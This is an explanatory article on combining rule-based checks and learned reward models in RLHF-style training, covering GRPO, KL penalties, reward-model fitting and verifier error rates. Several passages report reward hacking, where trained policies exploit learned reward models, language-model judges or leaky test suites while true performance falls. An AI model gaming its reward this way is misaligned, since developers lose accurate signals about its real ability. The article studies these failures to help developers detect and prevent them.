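# Combining rule-based and learned rewards in RLHF-style training of language models

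## Rule checks, learned reward models and the training loop they feed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores. The model answers a prompt, a scoring component rates the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the original form of RLHF, the score comes from a second model, which developers train on records of people choosing between answers. Since late 2024, developers have also made heavy use of scores from ordinary programs, such as a script that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Some projects use both, and their developers have to decide how to combine the two kinds of score into one number.

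The policy is the language model being trained. A rule check is a deterministic program that scores a response, such as an answer match, a unit test or a format check. A learned reward model is trained on preference data to give a response a numerical score. The training algorithm receives a single number for each response, the combined reward, whatever mix of signals a project uses.

### One training step

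*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this loop to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic. In each step, the policy answers 32 questions 16 times each, sampling at random so that the responses differ, for a total of 512 responses. Programs score each response for correctness (whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests) and format (whether the reasoning sits inside the required tags), and add the two scores with equal weight. The algorithm converts each total into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline, here the average of all 16 responses to the same question. It then changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens (word fragments) of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable. Over 10,400 such steps,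 the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For n responses to one prompt with scores r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a check pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With a single correct response among the 16, that response gets about +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every score equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

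The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a separate network that predicts the expected score. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the memory by using the group average instead. In the usual version of GRPO, each response is scored only at the end, and every token in it gets the same advantage. Training on a good answer with one bad paragraph therefore reinforces the bad paragraph too, at least until other samples in the group provide a contrast.

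For speed, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so by the later updates the policy differed from the version that had generated them. GRPO, like PPO, corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the text's current probability to its probability when it was generated. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a set range.

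### The objective and the KL penalty

Underneath the algorithm lies a simple objective. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π samples, r the reward and π₀ a reference model, usually the policy's starting point. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

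Developers accept this tradeoff because r only approximates what they want. A learned reward model is trained on responses typical of the starting model, so its scores can become meaningless on text unlike its training data. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward still means a better response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, added a KL penalty to guard against it.

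The objective has a known solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in their tutorial. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty, so only the ratio of reward scale to β matters. GRPO is an exception because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the doubling. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, since the constant drops out when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

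Projects apply the KL penalty differently. OpenAI subtracted it from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of itself. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that some recent projects with rule-based rewards omit the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that when the score comes from a learned reward model or a language-model judge, omitting the penalty invites reward hacking, in which the policy exploits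 errors in the reward.

### How a reward model learns from choices

People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score answers consistently, so RLHF starts from comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend on the difference between their scores:

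P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A reward difference of 0 gives y₁ a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The difference is the log odds of the choice. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser). The formula has to allow for inconsistent choices because labellers disagree. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

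The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, and the scale has no natural zero. Zeng and colleagues state formally that no unique reward function fits the preference data best unless the reward of some reference answer is set first. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the answers written by its labellers averaged 0.

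Shifting all of a learned reward model's scores by one constant sets their overall level but does not make them comparable across prompts. Every comparison used to fit the model is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to every cookery question would leave the fit exactly as good. A learned score of 2.0 therefore does not by itself mean "good", and 2.0 on one prompt is not evidence of a better response than 1.5 on another. This is why GRPO suits learned reward models, as *DeepSeekMath* notes. It subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, which removes any constant the reward model attaches to that prompt. A rule check's zero means that the response failed, so adding a rule check to a learned score combines a quantity that has a meaningful zero with one that does not.

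The preferences can also come from a language model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier language model judge each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised. It then averaged the judgements and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap between the two answers.

### One prompt, three kinds of signal

A model-graded rule is a third option between the program and the learned score. It is a written rule, and a language model judges whether a response meets it. A rubric is a list of such rules, often weighted and written for one prompt. For example, a prompt might read: "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. Explain to a ten-year-old how many minutes the journey takes, and put the number in a box." The correct answer is 145. The scores below are made up for illustration.

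| Response | Rule check: the boxed number equals 145 | Model-graded rule: "a ten-year-old could follow every step" | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare subtraction, 145 in the box | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Friendly step-by-step count with a slip, 135 in the box | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Friendly step-by-step count, correct, but no box | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The rule check finds the box, extracts the number and compares it with the correct answer. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it scores the third response 0 although the arithmetic is right, and it gives no credit for the explanation the prompt asked for. The score for the model-graded rule comes from a grader, a language model that receives the prompt, the response and the text of the rule and returns a probability that the rule holds. This score covers the explanation but not the arithmetic, because no rule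 was written for arithmetic. The learned reward model returns a single number for the whole response. The gap of 0.7 between its scores for the first two responses means it predicts that about two people in three would choose the friendly wrong answer over the curt right one. The scores don't separate the effects of tone, length and correctness.

With a model-graded rule, by contrast, a developer can at least read the criterion. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls this the main attraction of rubrics because explicit criteria make a reward easier to audit. It also cautions that a rubric that omits a requirement can mislead, however fluent the grader's feedback is. The grader can be wrong too. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a small policy trained on school-level maths problems learned to exploit its language-model judge, even though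 the judge had access to the correct answers, and the policy's true performance collapsed.

Rule checks can give partial scores as well as pass or fail. DeepSeek scored language consistency with a deterministic program that computed the fraction of words in the model's reasoning that belonged to the target language.

### What "rule-based" means

Papers use "rule-based" to describe both deterministic programs and rules graded by a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a "rule-based reward" is a program, and Ackermann and colleagues also reserve the term for deterministic checks. The "rule-based reward models" in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), however, are GPT-4 classifiers that use a rubric to sort responses into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. In OpenAI's later *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a grader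 language model estimates whether each written proposition about a response is true.

The term "verifier" is also ambiguous. It is most useful as a name for any program or model that judges a response against a reference answer or a test. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier supplies the reward, so the RLVR label does not guarantee that a program did the scoring. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) notes that some authors call a reward model a verifier or an evaluator, and it classifies hand-written rules as "model-free" reward models. Anyone comparing two papers on "rule-based" rewards needs to check whether a program or a language model evaluated the rules, because the two make different mistakes.

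### From preferences to verifiable rewards

The RLHF Book, an online textbook, traces preference-based training from control problems in 2017 through text summarisation to InstructGPT in 2022 and the public success of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's three stages (imitate demonstrations, fit a reward model, optimise against it) became the standard recipe. Explicit rules were added early. In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, whose reward added a model of rule violations and some programmatic checks to the usual preference score. OpenAI's GPT-4 graders followed in 2023. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and used such rewards in its final stage. DeepSeek-R1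 made the approach famous two months later. The RLHF Book describes RLHF and RLVR as parts of the same post-training sequence, in which preferences shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and verifiable rewards raise performance where answers can be checked.

Because of this history, two projects can pursue the same goal with very different rewards. A reward definition consists of the checks, the models and their versions, the method of extracting answers, the weights, the scaling and the KL penalty, which together determine the reward. Reward fragmentation means that projects use different, often unreported, reward definitions for nominally the same objective. The term is not standard, but the problem is familiar. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, observe that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from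 the effects of the algorithm, data and sampling procedure, which makes reported gains hard to interpret and harder to reproduce. Reward definitions can differ widely even within one company, as in two DeepSeek papers that both apply GRPO to mathematical reasoning. In the first, DeepSeek scored responses with a learned reward model, took 64 samples per question and set β to 0.04. For R1-Zero, it scored responses with programs, took 16 samples per question and set β to 0.001.

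## Dividing the work between rules and learned scores

A developer building a reward has to decide which prompts get a rule check, which get a model-graded rule and which get a learned score. The same decision can come up within a single prompt, as in the train-journey example.

A developer can route each type of prompt to its own reward signal or combine several signals to score the same response. With routing, an answer matcher might score only maths responses and a learned reward model only chat responses. With combining, a formula merges the scores, so the developer must decide, for example, how much friendliness makes up for a wrong answer. Routing avoids that decision on any one prompt, but the reward then leaves out whatever the chosen signal doesn't measure. Most of the published recipes below route first and combine only a little.

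### What decides the choice of signal

How to divide the work between rules and learned scores depends mostly on whether a reference answer or executable test exists, what that check doesn't measure, what each call costs, and how often the requirement will change.

Rule checks can leave a lot unmeasured. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, that R1-Zero, trained on rule checks alone, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, compared with 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1.

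If no test is available, it may be worth building one. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek did this for 7,655 programming problems whose official test cases are not public. An earlier language model wrote programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then used known correct submissions to remove invalid cases, and kept the cases that known incorrect submissions failed.

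RRules and learned rewards need different kinds of computation. A rule written as a program needs no space on a graphics processor, but running code takes time, so DeepSeek ran this code during generation and model scoring. A learned reward model needs one pass through a network, which can be very large. DeepSeek's helpfulness model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1. If a model judges each rule separately, every response needs one call per rule, so a training step with 512 responses and ten rules takes 5,120 calls.

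A developer can rewrite a model-graded rule in minutes, but changing what a learned reward model prefers usually means gathering new comparisons and training it again. Guo and colleagues gave the compute needed for retraining as one of their reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks.

### Four requests

A rule check is the obvious choice for a maths problem with a numerical answer, because the reference answer exists, the comparison takes almost no compute and the requirement will never change. However, the check does not assess the derivation, and it only works if a program can compare the answer with the reference. DeepSeek excluded proofs from its 26,000 maths prompts because their correctness is hard to determine, and used only multiple-choice questions for its 22,000 science prompts.

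Reducing a task to an easily checked form, such as multiple choice, can change the task. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from maths and engineering questions whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. Scores fell from 69.1 to 62.9 for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3 to 55.6 for Qwen3-235B. Some drop is natural, since picking from a list is easier than producing an answer. But in the example they analyse, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions. They also found that a widely used rule-based checker was fragile on such answers. For this kind of problem, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer is the better verifier.

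For a coding task, the test suite is the natural source of reward. It checks behaviour on the tested inputs, but not readability or most security flaws. Running it takes little compute for a competition problem and much more for a bug in a large repository. If the developer also cares about readability, a learned score or a model-graded rule can rank the programs that pass.

Suppose a user asks for a product description in exactly three paragraphs, under 120 words, in a tone that would suit a sceptical engineer. A program can count the paragraphs and words, but three short paragraphs of nonsense would satisfy those counts, and checking the tone needs a model-graded rule. The developer has to combine signals on one response because no single signal covers the request. The counting checks are easy to extend. *Tulu 3* has one checking function for each constraint template, and new prompts reuse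 these functions.

The last request comes from someone whose father died a month ago and who can't face going back to work. There is no reference answer or test to check the reply against. An organisation can still write rules for some of what it wants, such as offering no diagnosis and pointing to emergency help if the message suggests danger. A language model can grade replies against these rules, and the organisation can edit them when its guidance changes. Warmth and relevance are harder to write down, so a learned score is useful for judging them. But that score predicts which reply people would choose, and they may prefer a reassuring reply to one that raises a difficult point. A high learned score shouldn't make up for breaking a safety rule, which is an argument for a gate, where the learned score counts only if the reply follows the safety rules.

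### A selection guide from software tasks

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit published guide. It surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and condenses them into four steps.

The developer first bases the reward on the most reliable check the task provides. If tests need little compute, they are the main signal. If they need a lot, the developer runs them occasionally as a gate and guides selection with signals that need less. Without usable tests, the developer uses the closest substitute, such as ranking quality for code search, and verifies that it tracks real success. The developer then adds other signals to fill gaps, but never in a weighted sum that would let them offset a failed test. Posterior-GRPO, one system in the survey, rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes the tests.

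The third step is to decide how often to give rewards. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of working out which steps deserved credit to rewards that arrive only at the end of a response. Masud and colleagues advise rewarding at the finest level at which the feedback is trustworthy. If a compiler can verify intermediate steps, the developer can reward them, but if only the finished program can be tested, the reward has to come at the end. The last step is to match the evaluation to the reward, for instance by measuring test success when rewards are based on execution.

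The first two steps carry over well to other tasks, but matching the evaluation to the reward calls for more caution. For code search, the guide accepts the same ranking metric as both reward and evaluation, so the evaluation can't reveal whether a policy has learned to exploit the metric. For summaries of code, the guide recommends similarity to a reference text because benchmarks define success that way, although the survey notes that such scores capture shared wording better than shared meaning. A developer who wants useful summaries would do better to ask a language model whether each summary is accurate.

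### DeepSeek-R1: mostly routing

DeepSeek soon changed how it divided scoring between programs and learned reward models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using programs to score maths answers and code, and a learned reward model to score everything else. That model also judged whether free-form answers matched a reference. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues stopped using learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit these models in long training runs.

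For the second and final stage of reinforcement learning, they give the reward as

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

According to the accompanying text, the type of prompt determines which of the three terms apply. The first term applies to reasoning prompts and uses the same correctness and format checks as R1-Zero. The second applies to general prompts and adds a learned score to a format score. The language-consistency term applies to both kinds of prompt.

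General prompts are further divided into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own learned reward model. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer. The safety model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scores the reasoning as well. If the bereaved user's message were in the helpfulness set, the safety model would not affect the reward for the response.

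DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps with rewards from programs alone. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training on the preference signal may lead to reward hacking. In a run plotted in the supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

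Each reward signal seems to have improved roughly what it measured. Over the whole final stage, AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. In the earlier stage, which used no preference reward, AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0% and Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

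The size of the final gain is hard to judge because the published scores don't separate the last 400 steps from the 1,300 before them. DeepSeek also used the Arena-Hard prompt format to produce the training data for its helpfulness reward model, so the benchmark measures something close to what that model had learned to reward.

Even a simple added term can hurt performance on some tasks. DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more during training without it. Adding the reward kept consistency steady and left maths performance about the same, but made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the term because readers prefer the result.

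### Other open recipes

*Tulu 3* uses preferences and rule-based rewards in separate training stages. It first applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without scoring new ones. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, rewards come only from programs, which give a correct response 10 points and an incorrect one 0. This stage uses 29,946 prompts, made up of 7,473 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 14,973 prompts with checkable constraints.

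The developers also tried adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward on GSM8K, with six settings of the KL penalty. Correctness alone did better and gave less noisy results, so they advised against using the reward model's scores. That advice is sound for word problems with a single right answer, but the experiment covered no prompts where style or tact matters. They also found that the reward model made the best starting point for the network that predicts PPO's baseline.

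This stage produced modest gains, mostly on tasks where the checks applied. In the 8-billion-parameter model, GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

Alibaba used all three kinds of signal in the general training stage for Qwen3. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Rules check things like format. When a question has a reference answer, an earlier Qwen model scores the response against it, which avoids rejecting good answers for an unexpected format. A learned reward model scores responses to requests that have no reference answer.

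Two other developers replaced the learned reward model with a language-model judge on open-ended prompts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2 (2025), scored responses with programs and tests where it could. On other prompts, the model acted as its own critic, comparing its responses in pairs under written rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the critic on prompts with verifiable answers to ground its judgements. The Allen Institute for AI extended its Tulu 3 recipe in Olmo 3 (2025), adding code tests and a language-model judge for general chat.

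*AutoRule* (2025) combines rules with a learned score. A language model judges whether a response meets each rule in a list, and the fraction met is added to the response's learned score. With ten rules, breaking one lowers the total by 0.1. In the train-journey example above, the friendly wrong answer's learned score was 0.7 higher than the curt right one's, a gap as large as the effect of breaking seven rules. How much the rules matter in a plain sum therefore depends on the reward model's arbitrary scale.

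Aggarwal and colleagues use a single judge for every kind of prompt instead of dividing the work between rules and learned scores. They train a language model on verifiable tasks to reason about the quality of responses, then use its comparisons of several responses as the reward. They report better results than with either a learned reward model or a rule-based verifier, on maths and physics as well as on instructions without a checkable answer. A single judge is simpler to maintain, but its systematic errors affect every type of prompt, and it has to reason at length for each score.

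| Recipe | Prompts with a reference or test | Open-ended prompts | How the signals meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Programs; learned model for free-form references | Learned reward model | Routed |
| DeepSeek-R1, final stage, from Guo and colleagues | Programs for correctness and format | Helpfulness or safety model, plus format | Routed; language score added everywhere |
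| *Tulu 3*, reinforcement learning stage | Programs | None; preferences enter earlier through DPO | Routed by prompt source |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Programs, or a language model with the reference | Learned reward model | Separate criteria for each task |
| Kimi K2 | Programs and tests | Model's own comparisons under rubrics | Routed |
| Olmo 3 | Programs and tests | Language-model judge | Routed |
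| *AutoRule* | Not the focus | Model-graded rules and learned reward model | Added on each response |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Trained language-model judge | The same judge | One signal for all |

### Letting an agent choose the reward

In all of these recipes, people decide which signal goes with which prompt. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives that decision to a language-model agent, GPT-5 by default. The agent starts with a library containing one general reward model. For each query, it decides whether a reward function in the library fits. If none does, it either searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model and wraps it for use, or writes a checking program by drafting up to five plans and implementing the best. New functions join the library after a check.

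Feng and colleagues tested the selection step on RewardBench-V2, a benchmark for reward models. Choosing a reward model for each query gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 87.4% for an ensemble of the top models. The ensemble barely improved on the best single model, so most of the gain came from matching models to queries.

They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. The average score rose by 10.4% over the starting model for Llama-3.1-8B and by 61.9% for Qwen3-8B. A single learned reward model can do badly on mixed data. When one general reward model scored every task in the same experiments, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 60.5 to 11.3.

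The comparison with hand-made routing is harder to interpret. That baseline used numerical matching for maths, unit tests for code, a learned reward model for chat, and the average of a learned score and a word-overlap measure for translation. It raised Qwen3-8B's average from 29.1 to 44.4 but lowered Llama's from 37.8 to 33.6. On GSM8K, Llama dropped to 42.4 even though the baseline directly rewarded correct answers, but it reached 73.6 with the agent's rewards. The agent also writes answer-matching programs for maths, so the choice between rules and learned scores probably doesn't explain the gap. It might come from details of answer extraction or variation between training runs.

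Feng and colleagues report about 80% fewer paid tokens and 75% fewer GPU hours than when GPT-5 judges every response. But the check on new functions is limited to comparing a downloaded model's description with its documentation, and inspecting and running generated code. These steps don't measure how often a function misjudges a response, so developers have to measure that separately. Two runs may also assemble different libraries, so a project that uses such an agent would need to publish its final library.

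### What the reports leave out

Even detailed reports leave gaps. The supplement on DeepSeek-R1 has a table listing 17,000 coding prompts and 66,000 general ones. Its text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 questions on harmlessness, but doesn't make clear whether the table includes them. The reward formula has no coefficients, so readers can't tell how large a typical learned score was compared with the language score.

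Masud and colleagues found similar gaps across the software literature. Papers often combine reward signals in a fixed weighted sum but rarely report whether they first put the signals on the same scale. Many report final task performance but give too little evidence about the quality of the reward. Masud and colleagues ask researchers to remove each component in turn, measure the effect on the real task, and report results under different weights.

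Closed laboratories publish little about how they divide the work between rules and learned scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the rubric classifiers used for safety but not the full training method. Most public evidence therefore comes from developers who release their models and from academic experiments on much smaller ones.

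## Measuring each signal's errors before combining them

After choosing a signal for each kind of prompt, a developer can measure how often each signal is wrong before training. The developer samples answers from the policy, has people or a strong language model label each one correct or incorrect, runs the signal on the same answers, and counts the disagreements.

A signal's false-positive rate, FP, is the share of incorrect responses that it rewards, and its false-negative rate, FN, is the share of correct responses that it doesn't. Many audits report recall and precision instead. Recall is 1 − FN. Precision is the share of rewarded responses that are correct, and it depends on how hard the prompts are as well as on the signal.

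### Why random errors shrink the learning signal

Take a verifier that pays 1 or 0, and suppose its errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns 1 − FN on average, and an incorrect one earns FP. The gap between them is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that hands out rewards by coin toss.

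The gap J matters because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each response's reward. If a share p of the responses is correct, that average is FP + J·p, so correct responses get an average advantage of J·(1 − p) and incorrect ones get −J·p. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both advantages by J. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the average observed reward is J times the true reward plus a constant. The average update therefore keeps its direction but gets smaller.

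*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The rule-based verifier had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, so its J is about 0.90. The language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, so its J is about 0.50.

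Suppose the policy gets 400 of 1,000 responses right. The rule check rewards 358 of them and no incorrect ones. The model verifier rewards 335 correct responses and 202 incorrect ones. On harder prompts, where the policy gets only 100 of 1,000 right, the model verifier rewards 84 correct responses and 302 incorrect ones. Its J hasn't changed, but its precision has dropped from 62% to 22%.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap in advantage J/σ. False positives on hard prompts raise σ because they add many incorrect 1s to a group that should be nearly all 0s. In a large group where 10% of responses are correct, the rule check keeps about 94% of the gap that a perfect verifier would give, and the model verifier keeps about 31%.

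In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how this affects a whole GRPO training run. Their model predicts that incorrect answers die out if J is above 0, hold their share if J is 0 and take over if J is below 0. Training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. They tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python problems and flipping the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the language model solved about 12.8% of validation problems.

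| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning well. At a J of 0.3, false positives cost more than false negatives. The division by σ is a plausible reason, since the policy failed most problems early on. (The formula that Rad and colleagues derive for late training actually favours the verifier without false negatives.)

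The paper's title refers to the claim that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they don't settle this. They also had no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the paper's theory predicts a worse endpoint for a noisier verifier, because a weaker reward signal moves the policy less far from the reference model before the penalty balances it.

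### When the errors aren't random

An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A rule check that rejects "0.5" when the reference says "1/2" makes a systematic error. J is an average, so it doesn't distinguish this check from one that rejects correct answers at random, but the two can affect training very differently. With the systematic check, the policy may learn to write fractions. But if every correct answer in some topic takes a form that the check rejects, the policy gets no signal on that topic, however good the overall J is. Systematic false positives are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them.

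Cai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reward errors that depended on the answer's format. They set the false-positive rate to 20% for all formats, and the false-negative rate to 5% for some and 45% for others. This gives a J of 0.75 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, so the theory for random errors predicts slower learning. Instead, the model's average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after it. A positive J is therefore necessary, but it does not guarantee that training will improve the model.

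Average error rates can also hide problems in particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that accept too many programs but still separate right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts for a positive J, the share of wrong programs did not grow during training, and accuracy on held-out problems stayed within a preregistered margin of a clean run. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

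### Which way each kind of verifier tends to err

Answer-matching rules usually err by rejecting correct answers, because they compare text or expressions and fail to match an answer in an unforeseen notation. Language models that write out a judgement usually err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi found enough exceptions to conclude that the direction of error depends on what the verifier tests and who built it.

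Unit tests are rules, but they mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because they cover only some inputs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, passed 15.3% of the samples that a more extensive set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the more extensive tests also had errors. Tests written by a language model can reject correct programs. In one audit of bug-fixing tasks, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Even answer matching has false positives. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

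Models vary too. The table uses rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, with J worked out from them.

| Signal | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a maths reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

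The rows come from different studies with different labels, so small differences between them mean little. The wrong answers in the AceMath test were made by synthetically corrupting right ones, so the 2.0% figure may not hold for the mistakes a policy makes.

### Rule checks and model verifiers in one experiment

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on labelled responses, then trained policies with those verifiers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four maths training sets, generated two responses to each question and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses. Two people checked 1,000 labels, some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

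On answers from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule checks had a precision of at least 0.99 and average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. The correct answers they rejected were typically written in a different form from the reference, such as 45° for π/4 or a binomial coefficient written out as a product. Recall fell as the models answering the questions got stronger, apparently because strong models solve problems with more complicated answers. On a dataset of general science questions, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall dropped to between 0.35 and 0.58, which at the lower end means rejecting about two out of three correct answers.

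As a remedy, they tried a hybrid in which a language model checks only the responses that the rule rejects. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recall rose by about 3 points and precision stayed around 98%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with each verifier. The average over six benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rule check alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but more training with the rule alone did not close the 2.3-point gap. On science questions, a hybrid with a model made for verification beat the rule check by 3.6 points.

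Fine-tuning the small model on labelled verdicts raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on the responses that the rule had rejected. But when the tuned model was used as a reward, the policy scored 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the untuned model. This was hardly better than with the rule alone, and on a second maths dataset the policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule. Another verification model classified responses much better still, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.90, but the policy trained with it scored 57.0, no better than with the untuned small model.

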